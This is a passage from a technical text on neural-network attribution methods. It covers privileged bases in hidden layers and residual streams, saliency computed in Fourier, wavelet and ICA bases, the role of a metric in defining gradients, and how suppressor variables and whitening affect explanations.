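In a hidden layer, the nonlinearity can create a privileged basis. A ReLU replaces each negative coordinate with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Applied to the activations (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same activations are (0, −1.41), and a ReLU there would give (0, 0). Rotating before a ReLU is therefore different from rotating after it. If there is no nonlinearity between two linear steps, the second weight matrix can undo a rotation between them. A fully connected network can thus have privileged axes in its hidden layers even if its training is symmetric under rotations of the input.

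*Toy Models of Superposition* uses the word "neuron" only for the axes of a privileged basis. Such a basis encourages features to align with its axes during training, but the study found that they often don't. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested the role of the nonlinearity by building activation functions around different axes. The activations clustered around the new axes rather than the standard ones, which is good evidence that the nonlinearity causes the alignment.

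In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how much the axes matter to a human reader. They used the 256 units of a late layer in AlexNet, an image network that they had trained to recognise places. For each unit, they marked the regions of many images where its activation was in the top 0.5%, and compared these regions with human labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures and objects. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the two sets of regions overlapped in more than 4% of their combined area. The layer's score was the number of different concepts with a detector.

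After a random rotation of the 256 units, this number fell by 80%, even though the rotated layer contained exactly the same information. Smaller rotations lowered it gradually. The drop contradicted earlier research that had found no difference between single units and random combinations of them. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both networks it tested.

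So the argument that hidden coordinates are arbitrary fails for this layer. Scores for its units are easier to interpret than scores for random directions. But the experiment compared the original axes only with random rotations of them, and some other rotation might have produced more detectors.

### The residual stream

The coordinates should also be arbitrary in a transformer's residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds its results to. Layers read and write through weight matrices, so one can rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing the function the transformer computes.

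The coordinates nevertheless turn out to be special. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates sometimes took extreme values. The researchers measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for normally distributed numbers and higher if extreme values are common. If the axes were arbitrary, a token's coordinates should look like draws from a normal distribution. Their kurtosis was far above 3, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

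Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the extreme values. They replaced the usual normalisation step, which depends slightly on the axes, with a version that does not, but the extreme values remained. To test whether rounding errors were the cause, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed just as well, and their streams had a kurtosis of about 3. This left the Adam optimiser as the main suspected cause.

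Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same small model on children's stories with two optimisers. The kurtosis ended more than 100 above the normal value with Adam but stayed near the normal value with gradient descent and momentum, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *S2D* (2026) reviews similar evidence and concludes that the extreme values are avoidable artefacts of training. Adam may not be the whole explanation in larger models. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), replacing Adam with the Muon optimiser was not enough by itself to remove the extreme values, but a combination of three changes produced a 1.4-billion-parameter model without them.

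A privileged basis of this kind is a weak reason to prefer saliency scores computed in it. The models with rotated streams worked equally well, so the basis reflects how the model was trained more than what it needs to work.

Extreme values are only one sign of privilege, and the coordinates could also carry meaning. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) predicts that independently trained transformers share privileged axes inside their layers but not in the residual stream. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) looked for shared axes in the residual streams of 12 language models. They used some sentences to match each coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of another, then measured the correlation between the two on different sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after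 a random rotation. The difference is small, but the correlation was higher with the original axes in all 12 pairs of models.

De Varda and colleagues found the same pattern when they matched coordinates with linguistic properties, such as grammatical correctness and the pleasantness of a word, and with brain scans of people reading. Rotation reduced the correlation with the brain scans by 17% in one experiment and 27% in another. The advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and grew during training. The researchers suggest that a coordinate may get its meaning from a few neurons that write to it, possibly because of the Adam optimizer, but they did not test this.

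The best rotation found for each comparison beat the original axes in every model and for every target, usually by a wide margin. For the linguistic properties, a single rotation fitted to all 16 tasks did as well as a separate one for each.

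## Attribution in frequencies, wavelets and other chosen bases

People can have good reasons to want attributions for features other than the stored coordinates. A sound file, for example, stores thousands of air pressure readings per second, and it is rarely useful to know how much a single reading mattered. Engineers usually analyze sounds, heartbeats and vibrations by frequency. Several research groups therefore compute attributions for frequencies, or for other features they choose, without changing the model.

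### The inverse transform in front of the model

The construction has three steps:

1. Choose a transform T that turns the stored input x into features z = T(x), with an inverse T⁻¹ that recovers x.
2. Put the inverse in front of the model, which gives the function g(z) = f(T⁻¹(z)).
3. Apply the attribution method to g at z.

Since T⁻¹ undoes T, g gives every input the same score as f without any retraining.

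If T is an orthonormal transform, it rotates the features, and the third step gives the rule ∇g = Q∇f, so anyone who saved the signed gradient can compute the new map without running the model again. If a linear transform also stretches the axes, as whitening does to give the data equal variance in every direction, the construction still works, but applying the transform to the old gradient no longer gives the correct new one.

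The Fourier transform expresses a recording as a sum of waves that complete 0, 1, 2 or more cycles within it. Most frequencies have two coefficients, one for a cosine and one for a sine, and with suitable scaling all these waves form an orthonormal basis. The split between a frequency's cosine and sine coefficients depends on which moment is chosen as time zero. Changing that moment rotates the two coefficients into each other, which can change their separate scores. The length of the gradient over the pair and the sum of their integrated gradients (IG) scores stay the same, so it makes sense to give each frequency a single score.

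### Telling 1 Hz from 4 Hz

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, built a small classifier by hand so that they would know exactly how it worked. Its inputs are pure waves, cos(2πξt + φ). The frequency ξ varies around 1 Hz in the first class and around 4 Hz in the second. A convolutional layer has two channels, one with a filter that passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and one with a filter that passes those above. Each channel then applies a ReLU and averages the result over time. The positive half of a wave with amplitude A averages A/π, so a channel's output is

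f(x) = ab/π

where a is the amplitude of the input and b is the factor by which the filter multiplies that frequency.

In the time domain, IG highlighted readings at regular intervals, and the researchers could not tell from them how the input led to the output. A 4 Hz wave with amplitude 1 shows why. Assume a zero baseline and an ideal high-pass filter that leaves the wave unchanged. With N readings, the derivative of the output is 1/(2N) where the wave is positive and −1/(2N) where it is negative, so reading n gets the score |xₙ|/(2N). Every crest and trough gets the same high score, eight times per second, so the frequency shows only in the spacing of the peaks.

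In the frequency domain, the 4 Hz component gets the whole output, 1/π ≈ 0.32, and every other component gets zero. This matches how the classifier works, but it is weak evidence that the method can reveal this in general. A pure wave contains only one frequency, so all the other coefficients are already at their baseline and would score zero for any model. By completeness, the remaining frequency then gets the full output. The same thing happens in any basis with an axis along the input.

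The size of the score depends on the model. When Kechris and colleagues fed the network waves of many frequencies, the scores traced out the factor b for each filter. But each score equals the network's output for that wave, so plotting the outputs would give the same curve.

If the input is the sum of a 1 Hz and a 4 Hz wave, an ideal low-pass channel with a cutoff between them removes the 4 Hz wave. The derivatives of the channel's output with respect to the 4 Hz coefficients are zero, so that frequency scores zero even though it is present in the input.

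### Complex coefficients

Software usually stores the cosine and sine coefficients of frequency k as one complex number, zₖ = pₖ + jqₖ, where j² = −1. The original IG formula covers only real inputs. Kechris and colleagues treat pₖ and qₖ as two real features and add their scores:

IGₖ = ∫₀¹ [(pₖ − p′ₖ) ∂g/∂pₖ + (qₖ − q′ₖ) ∂g/∂qₖ] dα

Here the derivatives are taken along the straight line from the baseline z′ to z. In complex notation, the same score is

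IGₖ = 2 ∫₀¹ Re[(zₖ − z′ₖ) ∂g/∂zₖ] dα, with ∂g/∂zₖ = ½(∂g/∂pₖ − j ∂g/∂qₖ)

where Re stands for the real part. The 2 in front cancels the ½ in the definition of the complex derivative.

Completeness still holds because n complex coefficients are equivalent to 2n real ones. The function g is a real function of these 2n numbers, so the fundamental theorem of calculus applies as before. TensorFlow and PyTorch return the complex conjugate of this derivative, so the code has to flip the sign of the imaginary part.

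### Heartbeats, seizures and forecasts

Kechris and colleagues then applied the method to a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. Arm movements also add oscillations to the signal. In one recording, where the estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, the highest scores were at the heart's frequency and twice that frequency. In another, where the estimate was off by 26.78 beats per minute, the high scores were at frequencies unrelated to the heart.

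They also deleted the highest-scoring features, or kept only those, and measured how much the estimate changed. The table gives the average change in beats per minute for 15 people. A good ranking should produce large changes in the deletion rows and small ones in the other rows.

| Test | Frequency IG | Time IG | Random frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete top 3% | 66.4 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Delete top 25% | 133.6 | 50.9 | 37.0 |
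| Keep only top 3% | 38.0 | 94.6 | 123.7 |
| Keep only top 25% | 20.1 | 57.3 | 100.4 |

The comparison with random frequencies is the most informative because both columns involve the same kind of feature. It shows that the frequency ranking is far better than chance. The comparison with time IG is less clear because deleting a frequency damages a signal differently from deleting readings.

For a network that detects epileptic seizures in brain recordings, the researchers used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent sources whose mixture would produce the recorded channels. In their example, the component with most of the seizure activity got the highest score, and components with muscle noise got scores near zero. Keeping only the highest-scoring component changed the predicted seizure probability by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for keeping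 only a random component. Deleting the highest-scoring component changed the probability by 0.18, compared with 0.01 for deleting a random one.

The axes found by ICA are generally not perpendicular. IG still works, and its scores still sum to the change in the model's output from the baseline, but a component's score now depends on what the other components are, which cannot happen in an orthonormal basis. For example, the model 3x₁ + 4x₂ at the input (2, 1) with a zero baseline has scores of 6 and 4. If we keep the first axis and replace the second with the direction (1, 1), the input is one step along each axis and the scores become 3 and 7. The first component's score has halved even though its axis has not moved.

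In the last case, the researchers applied TimesFM, a forecasting model, to an artificial series made of an exponential trend and a seasonal wave. They split the input into these two parts and compared each part's score with its true contribution. For a distant forecast, where the error had grown from 0.2 to 2.14, the model underestimated the trend's contribution by 21%, while the seasonal part was only about 5% off. A saliency map over time points mostly highlighted the latest readings.

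### Virtual inspection layers

In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues describe this construction as a pair of extra layers. The first layer transforms the input and the second transforms it back, so the pair leaves the model's output unchanged, but the researcher can read attributions between the two layers. The pair can also go between two hidden layers.

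Their main attribution method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. To extend it to frequencies, let cₖₙ be the part of reading xₙ that comes from frequency k. If reading n has the score Rₙ, then frequency k gets

Rₖ = Σₙ (cₖₙ/xₙ) Rₙ

Each reading is the sum of its frequency components, so the frequency scores have the same total as the time scores. Converting the time scores to frequency scores requires only the existing scores, not the model.

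The formula also works on IG scores. With a zero baseline, Rₙ/xₙ is the average derivative aₙ, so Rₖ is the sum of cₖₙaₙ over all readings, which is the IG score of frequency k. Kechris and colleagues prove this equivalence for the Fourier transform. The equivalence can fail when a reading is zero, because its time score is then zero whatever the derivative, and the formula can't recover aₙ from it. For example, the model 3x₂ has two zero scores at the input (2, 0), and no formula can turn them into the 3 and −3 that IG gives after a 45-degree rotation. Applying IG directly to the new features avoids dividing by xₙ.

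To test the method, Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network to detect which of four frequencies were present in a signal that also contained others. They then measured what share of the positive attribution fell on the frequencies that determined the answer. With little noise, the share was 94% for LRP, gradient times input and IG, but only 51% for plain gradients. Using this share to judge the attributions assumes that a network with 99.9% accuracy uses only the frequencies that determine the answer.

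Two further experiments provide better support for changing the basis. The researchers added low-pitched noise to recordings of the spoken digit zero and trained a digit classifier on them. The network learned to rely on the noise and classified 98% of recordings containing it as zeros, whatever the digit. In the time domain, its saliency map differed from a normal network's mainly in the silence before and after the word. In the frequency domain, the attribution was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

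The other experiment used a heartbeat classifier with 95.3% accuracy. For a normal beat, the time map highlighted the sharp spike that cardiologists also look at, while the frequency map gave much of the attribution to frequency zero, the mean of the recording. Frequency zero had the highest score for 44.3% of the test heartbeats. No single reading represents the mean, so a time map can only spread the mean's influence over all the readings.

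### Wavelets

A Fourier coefficient describes a pattern that extends over the whole recording or image. Wavelets are short patterns, each with its own position and scale. The simplest are Haar wavelets, which extend the sum and difference of two pixels to longer rows. For four pixels, the orthonormal Haar coordinates are

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2, (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/2, (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₃ − x₄)/√2

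They measure overall brightness, the contrast between the two halves, and the fine contrast within each half.

| Model | Pixel map | Haar map |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2x₁ | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1.41, 0) |

A single wavelet feature represents the edge that the first model detects in the middle of the row, but the single pixel that the second model depends on is spread over three wavelet features.

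Kasmi and colleagues call their version of the construction the Wavelet Attribution Method. Writing W for the wavelet transform and z = W(x), they define the saliency of the coefficients as

|∂f/∂z| = |∂f/∂x · ∂W⁻¹(z)/∂z|

where the last factor is the matrix of derivatives of the inverse transform. They also adapt SmoothGrad and IG. Their SmoothGrad adds its noise to the image before the transform, so the noise does not depend on the choice of wavelet. They say that completeness requires a smooth wavelet, which would exclude Haar, but this restriction is unnecessary. The inverse transform is a linear function of the coefficients whatever the shape of the wavelet, so it is always differentiable.

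They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 400 sound clips and 298 three-dimensional medical scans, using insertion and deletion. "Faithfulness" is the insertion score minus the deletion score. These are the results for photographs with an EfficientNet classifier:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, pixels | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad, pixels | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.010 |
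| Saliency map, pixels | 0.148 | 0.140 | 0.008 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.364 | 0.303 | 0.061 |
| IG, wavelets | 0.419 | 0.049 | 0.370 |
| SmoothGrad, wavelets | 0.447 | 0.097 | 0.350 |

The wavelet versions score much better, but the test inserts and deletes wavelet coefficients for them and pixels for the others. Another measure, μ-Fidelity, is the correlation between the total attribution of random sets of features and the drop in output when those features are removed. Averaged over four networks, it was 0.228 for IG over pixels and 0.171 for IG over wavelets, so the wavelet version no longer had an advantage.

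Results for other data were mixed. On the sound clips, wavelets improved IG's insertion score from 0.267 to 0.436 but worsened its deletion score from 0.047 to 0.260. On adrenal gland scans, the wavelet version of IG had the best faithfulness score for one network (0.098). For another network, it scored −0.224, while SmoothGrad over the original voxels (three-dimensional pixels) scored 0.115.

Part of the success with photographs may come from ranking coarse wavelets first, which is a good guess for most photographs and networks. An earlier wavelet method, which Kasmi and three other researchers presented in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution*, had a μ-Fidelity of 0.191 on a ResNet-50. This fell to −0.037 when they merged the scales into an ordinary spatial map. They attribute the drop to the importance of coarse scales. Kasmi and colleagues also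 replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. The maps changed, but those from IG changed less than those from SmoothGrad. The researchers attribute this to a preference for coarse scales that even random networks have.

The researchers added up the attributions at each scale and found that adversarially trained networks relied more on coarse patterns than a standard network did. This agrees with earlier studies that filtered frequencies out of the images, but adding up attributions takes far fewer runs of the model.

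### Removing a frequency and removing a pixel

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Feature Attribution*, argue that deletion tests suit frequencies better than pixels. In their view, setting a Fourier coefficient to zero removes a component of the image, whereas setting a pixel to zero adds a spike that cancels the pixel's value and doesn't remove anything.

Both operations, however, subtract the part of the image that lies along one axis. In the two-pixel image (3, 1), removing the difference leaves the sum unchanged but changes both pixels. Removing the left pixel leaves the right pixel unchanged but changes both the sum and the difference.

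A better argument for frequencies would be that the damaged images look more like those the network has seen. Removing fine detail blurs a photograph, and blurred photographs are more common than photographs with thousands of scattered black dots. This would need checking for each network and set of frequencies, because removing a strong coarse wave leaves ripples across the whole image.

Liu and colleagues found that keeping 8% of the Fourier features preserved a vision transformer's decision for 80% of ImageNet photographs, and keeping 10% preserved a ResNet-50's decision for 70%. These figures partly reflect the photographs, since a few low-frequency waves carry most of the content of a typical one. To check this, the researchers also deleted frequencies in order of their strength in the image, and found that their own ranking worked better.

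Their ranking is not the gradient in Fourier coordinates, though. With F for the Fourier transform and ℓ for the loss, it is

|F(x · ∇ℓ)| − |F(x)|

where the dot multiplies the image and the gradient pixel by pixel. Multiplying two images pixel by pixel mixes their frequencies, so the first term at frequency k combines many frequencies of the image with many of the gradient. Doubling the loss also doubles the first term but not the second, which can change the ranking. The results therefore support this particular formula more than they support gradients in a Fourier basis.

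### Transforms that bend the path

All the transforms so far are linear, so they keep IG's path straight. A nonlinear transform, such as taking logarithms, bends it.

For the model x₁x₂ with baseline (1, 1) and input (4, 2), integrated gradients (IG) gives the two features scores of 4.5 and 2.5, which add up to the change in output, 7. If the features are log x₁ and log x₂ instead, the scores become 4.67 and 2.33. The straight path from baseline to input in log coordinates has its midpoint at (x₁, x₂) = (2, 1.41) instead of (2.5, 1.5). Each new feature corresponds to one old feature, so the change in scores must come from the change in path.

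Kechris and colleagues also use the complex cepstrum, a tool from speech analysis computed by taking the Fourier transform of a signal, then the logarithm, then the inverse Fourier transform. Halfway along a straight line between two cepstra, the strength of each frequency is the geometric mean of its strengths at the two ends, not the ordinary average. Silence can't be the baseline, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and a cepstrum of all zeros corresponds to a single click.

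A method can also change the integration path and still assign scores to pixels. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between an image and its baseline into patterns, then uses these patterns to choose the path.

### Choosing the transform

The same model can look quite different under different, seemingly reasonable transforms. In *CENDRe*, Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) looked for recurring patterns in the hidden layers of a network that distinguishes signals at 70–75 Hz from signals at 170–175 Hz. They then computed, under several transforms, which parts of the input each pattern responded to. The map over time was unreadable. The Fourier transform showed one pattern as a sharp peak in the lower band, but spread the other over a wide range of frequencies. A short-time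 Fourier transform, which analyses the signal in brief windows, placed the second pattern in the upper band and showed that it was active only at isolated moments. Wavelets showed the same timing, but could only place the pattern's frequency within their highest band, 100–200 Hz.

The length of the window also affects the result. In the four-frequency test by Vielhaben and colleagues, 80% of the attribution fell on the right frequencies when windows were half as long as the signal, and 36% when they were a tenth as long. Short windows locate events well in time but blur their frequencies, and this test measured only whether the frequencies were right.

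The basis that scores best in benchmarks varies with the dataset and the attribution method. Kechris and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions changed as they replaced features in order of importance, where a larger change is better. Fourier features scored higher than cepstral features on the Wafer dataset (0.77 against 0.24) but lower on the PAM dataset (0.21 against 1.18). In a test with spoken digits, wavelets gave the simplest maps of the four transforms they tried, but also the least faithful. When Vielhaben and colleagues ran insertion tests on a digit classifier, moving from time to frequency raised the score of IG from 0.34 to 0.60 but lowered that of LRP from 0.73 to 0.66.

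Kasmi and colleagues report that, for photographs and scans, three families of wavelets gave insertion and deletion scores that matched to eight decimal places. The scores for sound differed slightly. They take the identical scores as evidence that the choice of wavelet makes no difference to the explanations. But different wavelets have different coefficients, so deleting the top few should leave different images. Such exact agreement is therefore surprising and may come from how they ran the test. They also say that the choice affects what a reader sees, because Haar wavelets bring out edges and smoother wavelets bring out textures.

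*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) argues that Fourier and wavelet methods tie the user to a fixed set of patterns, and proposes dictionaries that can contain any patterns, including ones learned from data or measured in a laboratory. If a dictionary has more patterns than the input has coordinates, the same input has many descriptions. Suppose the patterns for a two-pixel image are left (1, 0), right (0, 1) and sum (1, 1)/√2. The image (3, 1) is then 3 × left + 1 × right, or 2 × left + √2 × sum. For a model that outputs twice the left pixel's value, gradient times input gives left a score of 6 under the first description, but under the second it gives left 4 and sum 2. With such a dictionary, the user has to choose both the patterns and a rule for describing inputs with them.

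Kechris and colleagues warn that a transform based on wrong assumptions will still produce clean-looking maps. ICA returns a full set of components even if the sources are not independent, and IG will divide the whole output among them. Computing the basis from the model would make the choice depend less on the user's assumptions, but the user would still have to decide what to compute.

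## Why a gradient needs a metric

Some transforms that researchers use for attribution, such as independent component analysis, stretch the axes or tilt them towards each other. The rule that the gradient turns with the axes, ∇g = Q∇f, then fails, because converting a list of partial derivatives into a vector in the input space requires a metric, a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

### Displacements and derivatives

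Let z = Ax be any invertible linear change of features. A displacement u, the step from one input to another, becomes Au. Write p for the list of partial derivatives of f. Since x = A⁻¹z, the chain rule gives the new list

p′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀp

Displacements therefore change by A, while derivatives change by its inverse transpose. Their dot product stays the same, because A⁻¹ cancels A:

p′ · (Au) = p · u

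A list that changes in this way is a covector. It assigns a number to every displacement, and this number is the same in all coordinates. Here, the number is the rate at which the output changes along the displacement.

Suppose a model has a single input feature, a distance, and its output rises by 3 for every metre. If the distance is measured in centimetres, the derivative is 0.03. Multiplying the derivative by a displacement of 2 metres, or 200 centimetres, gives a rise of 6 in either unit because the units cancel. Integrated gradients are independent of units for the same reason. But if the derivative is drawn as an arrow, the arrow's length depends on the unit. It is 3 metres long when the feature is in metres and 0.03 centimetres long when the feature is in centimetres, which is 10,000 times shorter.

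Leborgne (2023), in *Objectivity in continuum mechanics, an introduction*, makes this point with two observers, one measuring in feet and the other in metres. They agree on the rate of change along any displacement, but their gradient arrows differ in length by a factor of more than 10 (3.28 squared, since a metre is 3.28 feet).

With several features, a change of units can also turn the arrow. If the derivatives are 3 and 4 per metre, the arrow (3, 4) leans towards the second axis. Converting only the second feature to centimetres changes its derivative to 0.04, and an arrow of 3 metres by 0.04 centimetres points almost exactly along the first axis. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018) call this the "unit problem" in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*. The problem is worse when the features measure different kinds of things. A house-price model may have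 one derivative in dollars per square metre and another in dollars per year of age. Their squares have different units, so they don't add up to a length.

### The sheared map

Even when every feature has the same unit, the direction of the gradient can depend on the coordinates. Surace and colleagues imagine a mountaineer who plans the steepest route up a mountain by drawing a line perpendicular to the contour lines on a map. This works on an accurate map but gives the wrong route on a sheared one.

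For a numerical version, suppose that the ground rises by 30 metres per kilometre east and 40 metres per kilometre north. The steepest route goes 3 km east for every 4 km north and climbs 50 metres per kilometre. The hotelier's map puts the place x₁ km east and x₂ km north at the position

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₂

In these coordinates the height is 30z₁ + 10z₂, so the line perpendicular to the contours runs along (3, 1). On the ground, this line goes 2 km east for every kilometre north and climbs only 44.7 metres per kilometre travelled.

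The second coordinate has the same value on both maps, but the derivative with respect to it falls from 40 to 10. A partial derivative holds the other coordinates fixed, and raising z₂ without changing z₁ means walking a kilometre west for every kilometre north. The derivative with respect to one feature therefore depends on the whole list of features, as the scores of independent components did.

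To find the steepest route on the sheared map, the mountaineer needs to know how distances on it correspond to distances on the ground. A metric gives this correspondence as a symmetric positive definite matrix G, where uᵀGu is the squared ground length of a map displacement u. On the accurate map, G is the identity matrix. On the sheared map, its rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The displacement (1, 1) then has squared length 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, which is correct because it corresponds to one kilometre north on the ground.

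The gradient for the metric G is the arrow

v = G⁻¹p

The gradient v is the only arrow for which vᵀGu equals p · u for every displacement u, and it points in the direction where the function rises fastest per unit of length, measured by G. On the sheared map, the rows of G⁻¹ are (2, 1) and (1, 1), so the gradient is (70, 40). Converted to ground coordinates, this is (30, 40), the correct direction. In the example with one feature, G is 1 in metres and 1/10,000 in centimetres, so the gradient in centimetres is 10,000 × 0.03 = 300, which is again 3 metres.

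In general, a change of features z = Ax turns the metric G into (A⁻¹)ᵀGA⁻¹. The gradient v then becomes Av, so it changes in the same way as a displacement.

The mountaineer's mistaken route also follows a gradient, but one computed using distances measured on the sheared map. Surace and colleagues point out that this is a problem for theories in which the brain learns by following a gradient, because such a theory predicts no particular path until someone specifies a metric. Specifying a metric for n quantities takes n(n + 1)/2 numbers, or about 50 million for a photograph with 10,000 pixels.

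### Why rotations hide the problem

The inverse transpose of an orthogonal matrix Q is Q itself, so derivatives and displacements change in the same way. A rotation also preserves the Euclidean metric, for which G is the identity matrix. If the axes are only rotated, treating the list of derivatives as a displacement vector causes no error.

This convenience depends on choosing the Euclidean metric at the start. Other linear changes of coordinates can alter the angle between two lists of derivatives. For example, the derivatives of 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 3x₁ − 4x₂ are (3, 4) and (3, −4), and the angle between them is about 106 degrees. If we record the second feature in a unit half as large, the derivatives become (3, 2) and (3, −2), and the angle falls to about 67 degrees.

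The Euclidean metric is a natural starting point for the pixels of a greyscale photograph, since all pixels use the same brightness scale. A table with columns for age, income and blood pressure has no such default. Standardising the columns amounts to choosing the metric in which one standard deviation of each feature has length one. Surace and colleagues point out that dividing each quantity by its mean or maximum only replaces one arbitrary set of constants with another.

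One way to choose a metric is to look for a principle for deciding which changes count as equally large. Changes could count as equal if they take the same effort, or if they are the same in percentage terms. Under the second rule, a 1% change has the same length for every feature, so for positive features the derivative per unit of length is xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, the familiar gradient times input.

### A metric from the data

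The data can also supply a metric. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features. When a linear map A changes the features from x to Ax, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ. The inverse of a metric transforms in the same way, so we can set G = Σ⁻¹ if Σ is invertible. In this metric, a displacement is short if differences like it are common in the data and long if they are rare.

The gradient for this metric is Σp. For a linear model with weights w, it is Σw, which brain researchers call an activation pattern. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) proposed it for a different reason in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The weights show how to calculate the output from the measurements, but interpreting the measurements often requires knowing how each one varies with the output. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one measurement and the model's output.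 Dividing it by the output's variance gives the average change in that measurement per unit of output.

Suppressor variables can make the two descriptions differ sharply. These are features that have no statistical relation to the target but help a model predict it, usually by letting the model subtract noise. For example, if one sensor records a signal plus a hum and another records only the hum, the first reading minus the second gives the clean signal. The weights are 1 and −1, although the second reading alone contains no information about the signal.

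Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a noisier version. The target y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

x₁ = y + noise₁, x₂ = noise₂

If both noises have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the best guess for noise₁ is half of x₂. The best classifier subtracts this guess from x₁, so w is proportional to (1, −0.5). Using x₂ this way raises accuracy from 84.1% to 87.6%.

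The target adds 1 to the variance of x₁, so the rows of Σ are (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the pattern is

Σw = (2 − 0.25, 0.5 − 0.5) = (1.75, 0)

The suppressor's entry is exactly zero. (Using only the covariance of the noise, as Wilming and colleagues do, gives 0.75 instead of 1.75 but the same zero.)

They showed that plain gradients, integrated gradients, the usual form of SHAP and several other methods all give this suppressor a nonzero score. Ranking the features does not help, since a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. The suppressor also appears important in deletion tests, because removing it makes the predictions worse. The methods that gave it zero all used the correlations in the data, although one version of Shapley values used them and still gave it a nonzero score.

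### The arrow and its components

The metric determines which vector the gradient is, but not how to divide that vector into scores. The table describes the same model and data with three sets of features. In the second row, the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, so the features are (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2.

| Features | Weights | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | (1, −0.5) | (1.75, 0) |
| Axes turned by 45° | (0.35, −1.06) | (1.24, −1.24) |
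| x₁ and x₁ + x₂ | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.75, 1.75) |

After the rotation, both features have equally large entries in the pattern, and neither is a suppressor. This is correct because each now contains part of x₁ and so carries information about the target. The zero in the first row is specific to x₂, so someone who works with other features will not see it.

In the last row, the first feature is still x₁ and its pattern entry is still 1.75, but its weight has risen from 1 to 1.5. The weight changed because it is a partial derivative, which depends on which other features are in the list, unlike a feature's covariance with the output.

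Recent brain studies use patterns in this way. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts the weights of a model for magnetic brain recordings into patterns. It compares the patterns' absolute values between regions because their signs can depend on arbitrary choices such as the class labels. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses patterns for connections between brain regions. In both studies, the pattern entries refer to places or connections in the brain that researchers have reasons to ask about.

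### Whitening and its free rotation

Whitening changes the features so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. If z = Wx, this requires

WΣWᵀ = I, or equivalently WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

In whitened coordinates the data metric is the identity matrix, so the list of derivatives is again an arrow, as it was for rotations in the Euclidean metric. Whitening still leaves the choice of axes open. If W satisfies the condition, so does QW for any orthogonal Q, because WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW. For 64 features, the condition imposes 2,080 independent constraints on the 4,096 entries of W, which leaves a rotation with 2,016 free parameters.

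The suppressor example shows how much this freedom matters. Sphering uses W = Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, which keeps each new feature close to an old one. Cholesky whitening goes through the features in order and removes from each one whatever the earlier ones predict. For the model x₁ − 0.5x₂, the derivatives are:

| Whitening | Feature derived from x₁ | Feature derived from x₂ |
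|---|---|---|
| Sphering | 1.29 | −0.28 |
| Cholesky, starting with x₁ | 1.24 | −0.47 |
| Cholesky, starting with x₂ | 1.32 | 0 |

The length of the list is 1.32 in every row, which is the standard deviation of the model's output. The suppressor's score ranges from 0 to −0.47, although the model, data and metric are the same. Sphering uses the rotation that keeps the new features closest to the original ones, so it is only as well justified as the choice of the original features.

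### Whitened images with known answers

Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested whether removing correlations helps attribution methods ignore suppressors. They used artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels containing T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background, so they knew that a correct attribution should highlight the blocks' pixels. Smoothing the noise made neighbouring pixels correlated, so background pixels could act as suppressors. They used four tasks, one linear and three nonlinear, and three kinds of model: a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network.

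They applied 16 attribution methods with each of five transforms and measured two things. Precision is the share of the block's pixels that appear among the highest scores. The earth mover's distance is how far one would have to move the attribution across the image to make it match the block. Smoothing the background lowered precision, and the transforms reversed this to different degrees:

| Transform | Method | Average result |
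|---|---|---|
| Sphering | Inverse square root of the covariance matrix | Close to the level for uncorrelated noise |
| Symmetric orthogonalization | The same, with averages of products in place of covariances | Close to that level |
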